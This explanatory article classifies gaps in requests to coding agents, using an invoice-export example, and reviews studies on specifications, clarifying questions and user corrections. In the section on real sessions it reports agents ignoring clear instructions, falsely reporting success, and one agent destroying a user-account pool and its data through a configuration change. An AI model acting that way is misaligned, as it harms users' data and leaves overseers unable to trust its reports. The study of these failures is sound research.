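# Types of ambiguity in software tasks, and which communication channel resolves each

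## Five kinds of gap in a software request, and the ways to fill them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, searching the repository (the folder that holds the project's code and related files), reading and editing files, and running commands and tests. *The Missing Complement* (2026), a paper on how such agents find the code they need, describes each decision as depending on information scattered across many files. A person starts this work with a request in ordinary language, sometimes a single sentence, and the finished program reflects many choices that the request never mentioned.

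Most of the details a request leaves out are harmless, since few requesters care what the agent names a variable. A gap is a point on which the request permits several implementations, at least one of which the requester would reject. Any sizeable request will have some gaps, and carelessness usually isn't the reason. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that unspoken knowledge lets people communicate without spelling everything out, but causes confusion when the two sides don't share it. An agent new to a project shares little of this knowledge with the people who built it.

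### The invoice export

Suppose the owner of a billing product asks an agent to "let customers export their invoices as CSV." CSV is a plain-text table format that separates values with commas and opens in spreadsheet programs. The request has at least five gaps, each of a different kind, even though it looks complete.

A missing requirement is a fact or decision about what the software must do that the requester left out but could supply if asked, such as whether an export includes draft invoices. An unstated preference is one person's standing wish about how the agent should work or what their words mean. For example, the requester may dislike adding dependencies, which are outside code libraries the project relies on. A tacit convention is a practice the project's team follows but has not written down, such as storing amounts in cents and using a shared helper function to format them for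 people to read.

Conflicting constraints are two or more stated demands that no implementation can satisfy together and that have no stated order of priority. For example, the requester wants a customer's full history in one download, but the product limits every response to two seconds, and a long history will take longer than that. An unknown unknown is a need that neither the requester nor the agent has thought of, so neither can state it or ask about it yet. For example, neither has considered that many customers will open the file in a spreadsheet program that strips leading zeros, which will turn invoice 000417 into 417.

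### Four channels, and a way to do without them

A channel is a route by which information reaches the agent. One is the instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which stays in the repository and is read by the agent at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025), an empirical study of these files, lists architecture, test commands and coding conventions among their contents, and mentions one file with 329 lines in 74 sections. Products load these files differently, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents. Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's root folder down to the working folder, with the most local text last. Gemini CLI merges files of global, extension and project scope. Mistral Vibe loads the top-level files immediately and adds a nested one only when the agent reads a file beneath it. A global file belongs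 to a user rather than a project, so it is a good place to record that person's habits.

A task specification is a written description of one piece of work, agreed on before the agent builds it. For the export, it might be half a page describing which invoices to include and which columns to write.

Dialogue means questions and answers between agent and user, before or during the work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can clarify a client's incomplete requirements, with a language model playing the client. The model is instructed to explain the operations a question touches on, but not to add a complete list unless asked. Dialogue with a person has much the same limit, since an answer seldom goes far beyond the question.

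The last channel is reaction to output, meaning what a user says after seeing a draft, a prototype, a code change or the running program. Now that code costs less to produce, users can react to output much earlier in a project. One of the 20 interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, said that product managers now build a demo first because it costs so little, and that the first step may no longer be a requirements document.

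Sometimes the agent needs no message from anyone. Repository evidence is what it can find out for itself by reading the code or running it. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system, RepoNorm, that gathers such evidence before a task begins. It extracts the rules that a project's files state or configure, infers further ones from the way the code looks, and checks both against the repository. Each rule becomes a record

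$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

where *r* is the behaviour, *s* the files it governs, *c* the condition that triggers it and *e* any exception. For the billing product a record might hold: format amounts with the shared helper (*r*), in the reporting folder (*s*), whenever the code writes money for a person to read (*c*), except in transfers to the accounting system (*e*). RepoNorm then supplies selected records to the agent as a fixed package, which comes close to being an instruction file that nobody had to write.

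### Three questions that sort the gaps

The five kinds of gap differ in whether anyone knows the missing answer, whether those who know it realise they need to say it, and whether it applies beyond the current task.

It helps to name who holds the missing information. The requester knows about the drafts and the dislike of dependencies, and the team knows about the cents, but there is no one to name for the two-second limit or the leading zeros. Requesters may also not have decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a manager asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account and gets a written risk analysis. The manager can tell that it is wrong but not what would be right. According to the paper, better wording would not have helped because "there was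 not yet a message to word."

The two gaps with no holder differ in whether people realise that something needs saying. Anyone who compares the full-history demand with the two-second limit can see that a decision is due, but nobody has noticed that there is anything to decide about leading zeros. Drafts and cents differ in the same way. A requester who forgot about drafts will recognise the omission as soon as someone mentions them, but a team that has passed every amount through the same helper for years may no longer think of that practice as information.

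The decision on drafts differs from the preference and the convention in how long it applies, because it concerns only this export and they will both apply again next week. The preference and the convention differ only in whether one person or the whole team holds them. That difference is small, and it disappears in a project with a single developer.

| Kind of gap | Does anyone hold the answer? | Do they realise it needs saying? | Does it hold beyond this task? | Predicted channel |
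|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Yes, the requester | As soon as somebody asks | Usually not | Task specification, with dialogue for what it leaves out |
| Unstated preference | Yes, one person | Often only when the agent goes against it | Yes, for that person | Instruction file, of personal scope where the agent supports one |
| Tacit convention | Yes, the team | Rarely | Yes, for the project | Instruction file, unless repository evidence is enough |
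| Conflicting constraints | Not until someone decides | Yes, once the demands stand side by side | Sometimes | Dialogue |
| Unknown unknown | Neither requester nor agent | No | Nobody can say yet | Reaction to output |

The last column is a hypothesis. It assumes that a lasting answer belongs in a lasting text, that an answer somebody can give on request calls for a specification or a question, and that when nobody can frame the question, the only option left is to build something and show it. Each of these assumptions could fail in practice. The row for conventions already has a weakness, because the people who could write an instruction file are the ones who do not notice what is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on the unwritten knowledge that coding agents lack, calls it impractical to require developers to write out every such constraint.

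### Where the scheme comes from

Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and recording what a system must do, met these problems long before coding agents existed. Its researchers borrowed their vocabulary from a 2002 press briefing in which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In 2011 Pete Sawyer, Vincenzo Gervasi and Bashar Nuseibeh pointed to the combination he had left out, the unknown known, which is something a customer knows but does not tell the analyst. The customer may withhold it for advantage, may not see its value, may be unable to express it, or may not realize they know it. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) think the withholding is probably unintentional.

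*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes 34 staged interviews between one analyst and customers with an idea for a product. In one example, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the photographs he would need existed only on paper, but this didn't strike him as relevant. The analyst assumed there was a digital archive, and learned there wasn't one only by happening to ask whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files.

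Researchers define the known unknown differently. For Ferrari and colleagues, it is information that the customer has not expressed but that the analyst knows or suspects the customer has, so there is someone to ask. Sporsem and colleagues classify it as unknown to users, who may be unaware of it or have forgotten it, while developers know that they lack it. The difference matters for an agent because, under the second definition, the user may be unable to answer even a well-aimed question. A missing requirement, as defined above, fits Ferrari's definition once the agent suspects that the requester has an answer.

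Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, describe knowledge by whether it is accessible, expressible, articulated and relevant, a framework they take from Gervasi and colleagues. Ferrari and colleagues use the same terms to define one form of tacit knowledge. With *c* for the customer, *a* for the analyst, *k* for what the customer did put into words and *k\** for the related thing behind it:

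$$\text{tacit}(k^*) = \text{relevant}(k^*) \wedge \text{accessible}_c(k^*) \wedge \neg\,\text{expressible}_c(k^*) \wedge \text{articulated}_c(k) \wedge \neg\,\text{accessible}_a(k^*)$$

So the customer has access to relevant knowledge but cannot express it properly, and says something related that doesn't convey it to the analyst. The rule about drafts differs only in that the requester could have expressed it but didn't. The cents convention is somewhere between these two cases, since any developer on the team could explain the helper if something reminded them of it. The scheme doesn't cover conflicting constraints, because both demands are known knowns and the agent lacks a decision between them.

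### Why a tacit convention is not an unknown unknown

The two look identical to the agent. *PRAXIS* reports a run in which the agent finished with full confidence and submitted well-formed code that failed every test, because it depended on an undocumented agreement between components. The agent saw no reason to investigate further, so it had no basis for a search or a question. An agent that writes raw cents into the export, or never thinks about leading zeros, is in the same position.

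The team already knows the answer about cents, so a colleague who reviews the code will spot the mistake. The project also has traces of the answer in every other place where the code calls the helper. These may be some distance from the export (*PRAXIS* stresses that such knowledge is dispersed along the dependencies between components), but a diligent search can find them. If the product has never produced a CSV file before, however, there may be no trace of the answer about leading zeros, and no reviewer who knows it.

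"Nobody knows" always means that nobody in the conversation knows. Ferrari and colleagues give the example of a smart lift whose customer and analyst discussed functions and safety at length but never thought of certification. Certification rules are public, but the two of them needed another source, a person or a document, and did not know that they needed it. Similarly, an agent that remembers from its training what spreadsheet programs do to leading zeros can ask the requester about them or propose a fix, so the problem is not an unknown unknown for that agent. After the first customer complains about invoice 417, keeping the zeros is a plain requirement for whoever works on the next export, and a few exports later it may well be a convention, quite possibly an unwritten one.

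Sutcliffe and Sawyer call unknown unknowns the most difficult question in elicitation. Their conference slides rate prototypes as having "limited potential" for unknown unknowns and list open-ended interview questions as a way to reach them, which counts against the last row of the table. This judgement comes from a literature survey on human analysts and includes no measurements, but the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues suggest the same. They collected 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous. Through conversation alone, 16 per cent of the remarks from customers with a computing background led to an unknown unknown, as did 12 per cent of those from other experts. In one case the analyst wondered how a swimming tracker would determine the length of a lap, and the customer realised that the device had to detect when the swimmer turned. Ferrari and colleagues warn that their figures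 do not validate anything, but the figures make it hard to believe that only finished output can reveal such needs.

### Sorting by language

An older approach classifies unclear requests by what is wrong with their wording. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) quote an IEEE standard under which a specification is unambiguous only if every requirement in it has one interpretation. They warn of unconscious disambiguation, where a reader assumes the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one.

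Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, apply the linguistic division to code written by language models. They use four types:

- Lexical ambiguity sits in a word. A function that keeps strings containing a "pattern" may look for literal text or for a regular expression (a formula that matches many strings), and for the input "a\*" one reading returns nothing where the other returns three strings.
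- Syntactic ambiguity sits in the grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word may refer to the sorted list or to the original.
- Semantic ambiguity sits in a phrase. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 can leave 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
- Vagueness is an omitted detail. The "product of the digits" of 3526 is 180, or 15 if the requester meant only the odd digits.

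A requirement *R* counts as ambiguous for them when two plausible interpretations give different functions:

$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R),\ \exists\, x:\ F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

That test is clear and useful for finding sentences that need attention, but the agent can't use it to decide whom to ask, because the same ambiguity can be resolved in different ways. In the running example, "invoices" may or may not include drafts. If the product has never had an export, the requester must decide. If the code already has a function that lists a customer's invoices and leaves out drafts everywhere else, the answer may be a convention that the agent can find in the code.

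The test also misses several of the invoice gaps. Two exports that differ only in whether they use a new library return the same file for every input, so the requester's dislike of dependencies creates no ambiguity under this definition. The test doesn't catch the leading zeros either, because the exported file is correct and the damage happens later, in another program. Yang and colleagues leave out pragmatic ambiguity, which rests on implied intentions and assumptions, because it rarely appears in requirements for a single function. It probably accounts for most of the ambiguity in requests for whole features. Most of the ambiguities that Ferrari and colleagues found depended on the context of the interview, especially on what the analyst already had in mind. The classical lexical, syntactic and semantic clues accounted for very few.

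Wording seems to affect whether an agent notices a gap. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took well-specified tasks and either deleted a piece of information or replaced it with something vague, such as "the file". Vague phrases often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas a clean deletion could let them see that something was missing and ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found apparently the opposite: missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. But in their experiment no one replied when an agent asked. In their estimate of what full answers would have been worth to the runs that did ask, tasks with a missing goal ranked above tasks with an ambiguous one. Both findings can be right if omissions do more harm and are easier to ask about.

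### Sorting by subject matter

Both of these papers divide gaps in yet another way, by what the missing information concerns. Pu and colleagues use goals, constraints, inputs and context. They also score each piece of information for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent infer it?), and rank it by

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

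Guessability also matters when using the table above, because an agent needs no channel for a gap it can close from repository evidence. Guessability is easy to overrate, though. Pu and colleagues made 233 incomplete versions of 13 tasks set in a simulated software company. Agents failed every trial on 146 of them, had mixed results on 54 and reliably inferred the missing piece in only 15. The other 18 had turned into different but valid tasks. The selection took the priority score into account, so agents may do better on ordinary requests.

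Huang and colleagues compared the effects of unclear goals, context and constraints on 48 tasks, each written in one complete and six incomplete versions. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), three times per setting, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use an average of 66,600 more tokens, the units of text a model processes. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0.

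The study's design accounts for part of that last figure, because it scored agents on rules that some versions of the task never mentioned. The figure is still the most useful of the three for understanding the gaps in the invoice request. A constraint in this sense may come from the requester or the team, or nobody may have decided it yet, so the label doesn't show where to look for it. It does suggest what will go wrong if the constraint is missing. An agent that doesn't know that the requester dislikes dependencies will probably deliver an export that works and passes its tests, and nobody will notice the unwanted library unless they read through the changes.

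## Missing instruction or ignored instruction: what real sessions show

When someone does notice the unwanted library in the invoice export, writing down the rule against new dependencies helps only if the agent didn't already have it. If an instruction file contained the rule and the agent added the library anyway, a second copy adds nothing. So the first step, before choosing a channel, is to find out what information the agent had.

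Suppose the export shows raw cents. If the team knows the convention but never recorded it in code or documents, the information was absent. If dozens of files call the formatting helper and the agent never opened one, the information was available but unread. If CLAUDE.md includes a rule to use the helper and the agent loaded that file, the instruction was stated and ignored. A message supplies new information only in the first case. It can still help in the other two by pointing to a file or repeating a rule, but unread information calls for a better search, and an ignored rule calls for enforcement, such as a test that fails when raw cents appear.

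*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical ignored instruction. The agent has a standing instruction to run the tests after every edit, and it does so for a few turns, then stops as the conversation grows. The paper reports that this kind of drift occurs consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that adherence similarly declines as an agent writes more code. The first paper's remedy is a short reminder at the right moment that repeats an existing instruction without adding a new one.

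The boundaries are not sharp. *ContextBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find relevant code, reports significant gaps between the code that agents retrieve and the code they use, so opening a file is weak evidence that the agent took in its contents. An agent can also have every fact it needs and still fail. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) examined near misses, in which the agent's code failed between one and four tests. In one, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. The paper concludes that none of these failures happened for lack of a fact that an AGENTS.md file could have supplied. That seems right for instruction files, but one sentence in a task specification might have prevented another near miss, in which the task called for renewing a login token proactively and the agent only retried after a failure.

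### Sixteen thousand corrections

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how often instructions are missing and how often they are ignored in ordinary work. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. Of those sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files inside the project. The other 5,785 were command-line sessions from the April release of the dataset presented in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). About three in five sessions took place in a code editor with a built-in assistant, such as Cursor, and the rest at the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

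Tang and colleagues counted an episode only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to analyse each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only next to an instruction in turn 3. The model produced 29,896 records of episodes, each with quotations from the log. Many of these records were wrong; in a sample of 100, some flagged behaviour the developer had not complained about, and others attributed faults to the agent that the log could not show. A second pass discarded every record whose quotations did not support its claim, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. They also read 30 sessions for missed episodes and scored coverage at 1.77 out of 2.

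The model then assigned each episode one or two causes, so the columns below add up to slightly more than 100. The last column is an interpretation, since Tang and colleagues don't sort causes this way.

| Cause | All sessions (%) | Editor (%) | Command line (%) | Closest state of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36 | 17.65 | 11.15 | Absent |
| Acting before gathering project state | 11.11 | 11.94 | 9.58 | Available but unread |
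| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49 | 29.96 | 48.50 | Stated and ignored |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.18 | Stated and ignored |
| Default habit overriding an instruction | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.10 | Stated and ignored |
| Doing more than the request | 9.47 | 10.65 | 7.29 | None of these |
| Cannot determine | 26.85 | 28.97 | 22.94 | Unknown |

Agents failed to follow a clear instruction more than twice as often as they failed because an instruction was underspecified. Even if missing information caused every undetermined episode, it would account for only 42 per cent of episodes. The true share is probably lower, because the undetermined episodes are concentrated in faulty code and false reports of success, where an unstated requirement is one of many possible explanations.

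Underspecification shows up mainly as misread intent, which accounts for 26.95 per cent of all episodes. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10 per cent of those to a consequential gap in the request. In one such episode, a developer asked an agent to paginate a page of trending memes. The agent built infinite scroll and called it pagination, and the developer's next message asked how to get to the next page. Neither had noticed that the word allowed two designs. One question, or a one-line specification mentioning page buttons, would have settled it.

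In other cases, the information is available but the agent doesn't read it. A developer asked an agent for more thorough tests, and it wrote one that expected a date function to return 1961, when the function returned 1936. The developer didn't need to specify the year, because the agent could have found it by reading the function it was testing.

The ignored instructions include requests to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list and to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved them. In some sessions agents kept breaking such rules after repeated complaints, so more explanation would hardly have helped.

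### How firm is the line between absent and ignored?

One published example shows how hard it can be to tell a missing instruction from an ignored one. A developer wanted passwordless login. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the pool of user accounts and destroyed existing data, and a later change would have deleted the pool again. The model labelled the cause as failure to follow an instruction. But according to the description in the same record, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, which suggests that nobody had stated it before the first deletion. The developer had made it very plain by the second attempt, so the label fits only that attempt.

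The cause labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels 72 per cent of the time, and the two experts had matched each other only 65 per cent of the time before they discussed their differences. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled a fixed set of episodes and agreed with GPT-5.4 on cause in 60 per cent of them. The 21-point difference between ignored and underspecified instructions would probably remain despite errors of that size, unless most of the errors were in the same direction. They might be, because "failure to follow" covers any broken instruction that no more specific cause explains.

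Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, reached a similar ordering by hand. They and their annotators read 378 programming conversations with older chatbots and put ambiguous instructions at 3.84 per cent and incomplete ones at 4.39 per cent. One user, for example, asked for "a streaming API client", which could refer to several incompatible technologies. When the researchers ran six models on a separate benchmark, they found that omissions of something the user had already required were pervasive and unclear instructions were less frequent. The chatbots had no repository to search, so the study cannot distinguish information that was missing from information that was available but unread.

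### Editors and the command line

Underspecified instructions account for 17.65 per cent of episodes in editors and 11.15 per cent at the command line, while ignored instructions account for 29.96 and 48.50 per cent. These are shares of complaints, which are rarer at the command line (0.051 episodes per user turn, against 0.132 in editors), so the larger share of ignored instructions there does not show that command-line agents are worse at following instructions. Multiplying each share by the episode rate gives roughly 2.3 episodes of underspecification per hundred turns in editors and 0.6 at the command line, and about 4.0 and 2.5 episodes of ignored instructions. Both problems are less frequent per turn at the command line, though a turn there may cover much more work.

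Tang and colleagues do not attribute the contrast to the interface, because the agents and tasks also differ between the two settings. The main differences still persist when they compare only SpecStory sessions. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one project in which AI wrote all the code, also found that corrections were much rarer in its command-line sessions than in an earlier collection of editor chats. It suggests that agents may have become better at following instructions, but one project is not enough to establish this. The earlier collection comes from *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that developers refine their requests progressively instead of specifying whole tasks at the start.

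### What a log of complaints leaves out

Only 1,504 episodes in the misalignment study, or 9.33 per cent, had a visible resolution, partly because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Of these, 91.49 per cent were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves unprompted in 2.99 per cent. The study's method also undercounts self-correction, because an agent that catches its own mistake before anyone complains usually leaves no episode to count. The 91.49 per cent therefore largely reflects how the study identified problems, and is poor evidence that reaction to output is the best channel for resolving them.

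Developers who quietly fix the code themselves are missing too. *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark in which users edit files while an agent works, reports that 59 per cent of SWE-chat sessions contain repository changes by the user. Many of those changes are presumably ordinary work, but some will be silent repairs. Tang and colleagues expect some failures to go unrecorded more often than others, because people complain about broken rules but correct small coding mistakes themselves. This probably makes ignored instructions look somewhat more common than they are.

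For the same reason, the 15.36 per cent does not measure how often requests have gaps. Nobody complains when the agent fills a gap correctly by luck, or when a wrong choice goes unnoticed, like the extra library in the export. Estimating how often gaps occur would require examining requests before the agent acts on them, including those that later turn out well.

The causes also don't correspond to the five kinds of gap. Missing requirements probably make up much of the underspecified group. The study deliberately excludes unstated preferences, on the grounds that chat logs can't support reliable claims about them. Once a developer states a preference, however, breaking it counts as violating a constraint, which is why the study includes the requests to stop asking for confirmation. A breach of a tacit convention could count as underspecification if nothing in the project reveals the convention,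 as premature action if the code reveals it, or as undeterminable if the log doesn't show which is the case.

Conflicting constraints rarely appear in the results. An early version of the coding scheme had a category for inconsistent instructions, but it applied to only 0.11 per cent of episodes, about 18 in all, and the researchers merged it into underspecification. Real conflicts may be more common, because when an agent meets one of two incompatible demands, the developer will complain about the other, and the complaint will look like an ignored instruction. With unknown unknowns, the developer had no intention on the point when the agent acted, so there was none for the agent to misread. If the developer has a change of mind on seeing the result, that counts as a new request unless the model misclassifies it as a correction.

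### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues measure friction more broadly in SWE-chat. Participating developers install Entire, a logging tool that saves each session's transcript to a separate branch of the repository, links it to the resulting commit, and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. The developers are early adopters working in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the repository of Entire's maker.

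In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7 per cent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent. The pushback figure mixes all the states described above, so it doesn't measure how often the agent left a necessary question unasked. The model that labelled the messages was instructed to count a message as a correction if it supplied missing context, repeated an earlier instruction or changed the requirements partway through. Bug reports and plain refusals also counted as pushback. On 100 messages labelled by people, the model matched the human labels 79 per cent of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67 per cent of the time on which kind.

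Anthropic's breakdown of why users interrupt Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, has a similar difficulty because its largest category, at 32 per cent, combines missing technical context with corrections. Changed requirements account for 5 per cent. When Claude stopped to ask, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent of cases and to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent.

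Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4 per cent of the lines agents produced survived into a commit, up from 44.3 per cent in the April release. Users chose not to keep most of the rest. The later data cover more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that any one agent improved. The true share may be lower, because the dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. The discarded code also doesn't show whether the user rejected it because of a missing requirement, an ignored one, a bug or a change of mind.

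Users often interrupt Claude Code when its plan is ready and it has not yet changed any code. The step that ends its planning mode makes up only 0.1 per cent of the agent's tool calls in the dataset, but it was the last call before 14.7 per cent of interruptions.

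## Missing requirements: written specifications and questions before work starts

When an agent has a plan but no code is also a good time to supply a missing requirement, because nobody has to undo anything. In the billing example, one sentence from the owner about draft invoices would be enough, either written into the task specification or given when the agent asks.

### From a request to a list of tasks

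In specification-first tools the agent drafts the specification and the requester corrects it. Kiro, a development environment that Amazon released as a preview in July 2025, would handle the invoice export roughly like this:

1. Kiro writes a requirements file. It turns the request into short user stories and gives each one acceptance criteria in a fixed pattern: when a certain event occurs, the system shall respond in a certain way. One criterion might be that when a customer requests an export, the system shall write one row for each issued invoice.
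2. The owner corrects or approves the requirements. Kiro then writes a design file, which covers the components, data and interfaces involved and how the code should handle errors.
3. Once the owner accepts the design, Kiro divides it into a checklist of coding tasks and notes which requirements each task serves. The agent works through the list.

GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of open-source commands and templates from September 2025, takes a similar approach and works with several coding agents. It begins with a "constitution", a file of principles for the whole project that serves as an instruction file. The specification then covers what the software should do and why, leaving the choice of technology to a later plan. Its template instructs the agent to mark unclear points instead of guessing. In an optional step, the agent then asks the user questions and adds the answers to the specification.

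Such a draft helps largely because it exposes the agent's assumptions. An owner who never thought to mention draft invoices may well question the words "each issued invoice". But this works only for points the draft covers. If neither the agent nor the owner thinks about customers who pay in two currencies, the owner can approve a specification that omits them. An owner who skims a long document may also approve an assumption without noticing it.

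Even a writer who can consult the finished program leaves out requirements. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write detailed requirements documents for 480 existing open-source programs, giving it access to each program's source code and tests. They checked the documents by having Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild the programs from them and inspecting the test cases that failed. When a document had omitted or misstated a requirement, they revised it and repeated the process. The owner of a new feature has no finished program to check against, so the first draft of an ordinary specification probably has more gaps than these did.

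### Three versions of the same issue

Asking shifts the work to the agent, which has to notice the gap, put a useful question and then act on the reply. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, set up an experiment that separates the cost of missing information from the benefit of asking. They took 500 GitHub issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) from SWE-bench Verified, a collection that human reviewers had already screened for clarity. GPT-4o shortened each issue, keeping its technical terms and dropping much of the detail. The agents then worked under three conditions:

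- Full: the agent receives the original issue and cannot ask anything.
- Hidden: the agent receives the short version and cannot ask anything.
- Interaction: the agent receives the short version and can question a simulated user, a second language model that holds the original issue.

The simulated user answers only from the original issue, and if a detail isn't there, it replies that it doesn't have that information. Comparing Full with Hidden shows how much the missing details lower performance, and the gain from Hidden to Interaction shows how much of that loss asking questions recovers.

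Interaction raised the success rate of all six models significantly, by up to 74 per cent relative to Hidden, but none matched its own results under Full. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89 per cent of its full-information performance, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. These results required a prompt that made asking compulsory. Without it, the models went ahead on most issues, asking no questions. Encouraging them to ask was not enough either, because most could not reliably distinguish an incomplete issue from a complete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask.

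Agents sometimes asked the simulated user which files needed changing, which is not a missing requirement because an agent can work it out from the repository. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 per cent of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 38 per cent of the others. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. The issues in each group may differ in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that part of the benefit of interaction came from the user telling the agent where to look. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked for the locations, received them, and then searched the code anyway.

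The shortened issues also gave less information than most vague issues in real projects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the two and found that the real ones had more code snippets, error messages and links. Results from the Hidden condition therefore probably overstate the harm done by an ordinary vague issue.

### Which missing facts do the most damage?

A follow-up by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examines which details are worth asking for. It starts from 112 SWE-bench issues that expert reviewers had rated as badly underspecified, with written reasons. Two of the researchers sorted those reasons into six categories, then checked 50 further issues and found no need for a seventh:

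- error information, such as a stack trace (the program's record of where it crashed);
- expected behaviour, or what should happen instead;
- implementation details, such as whether to change existing logic or start afresh;
- external references, such as documentation behind a dead link;
- reproduction steps, or how to make the fault appear;
- version and environment, such as which release of Python is running.

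The paper contradicts itself on how often error information and expected behaviour are missing. In its table, error information is missing from 65 per cent of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33 per cent, but its text reverses the figures. The paper argues that the information people omit most often isn't the information agents need most, and its main example is expected behaviour. If the table is right, that example doesn't support the argument, because error information is both the most often omitted and the most valuable.

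To measure the effect of missing information, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, leaving out a random selection of the categories present. They gave 700 of these versions to an agent that ran Seed OSS 36B, an openly available model, and could not ask questions. The success rate was 43.8 per cent with the complete issues and 23.7 per cent with the incomplete ones.

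They then used Shapley values to divide responsibility among the categories. The method comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. A player's contribution depends on who is already on the team, so the method averages over every order in which the players could join. For a category *i* out of a set *N* of six,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

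where *v(S)* is the predicted chance of success when the issue contains only the categories in *S*. Take an invented case with two categories. The agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time with neither, 40 per cent with error information alone, 30 per cent with expected behaviour alone, and 44 per cent with both. Error information adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. By the same reasoning, expected behaviour is worth 7, and the two values add up to the full 24-point gain.

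The researchers trained three statistical models to predict success from six yes-or-no flags, one per category, and computed the values from those predictions. They report the average size of each category's values, ignoring sign. This shows how strongly the predictions depend on a category, which is not quite the same as how many extra tasks the agent would solve.

Error information scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and external references at 0.036. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not a significant ranking. They describe their predictive models as more than 80 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. But if only 23.7 per cent of the runs succeeded, always predicting failure would be right 76.3 per cent of the time. Unless the researchers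 rebalanced the data, the six flags improve on that guess by much less than it appears.

The ranking also reflects work on existing code, much of it fixing bugs. A stack trace helps because it points to the faulty lines. Nothing has crashed in the invoice export, so there is no trace to ask for, and almost all the agent needs to know is the expected behaviour.

### Questions that somebody can answer

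A question about the right topic is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable if the complete issue contains the answer and the incomplete one doesn't. "Share the stack trace" is a good question because a user who has just seen the program crash can copy the text from the screen. But a person reporting a fault has usually never seen the order in which internal components process a request, so the agent would do better to read the code than to ask "What is the middleware execution order?" Answerable questions from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano tended to request something small and concrete that the user could observe or copy, though they differed only slightly from unanswerable ones in each of these respects.

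The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a module with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions and leaves the coding to the agent. It first learned from 3,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded sets of questions according to

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}})$$

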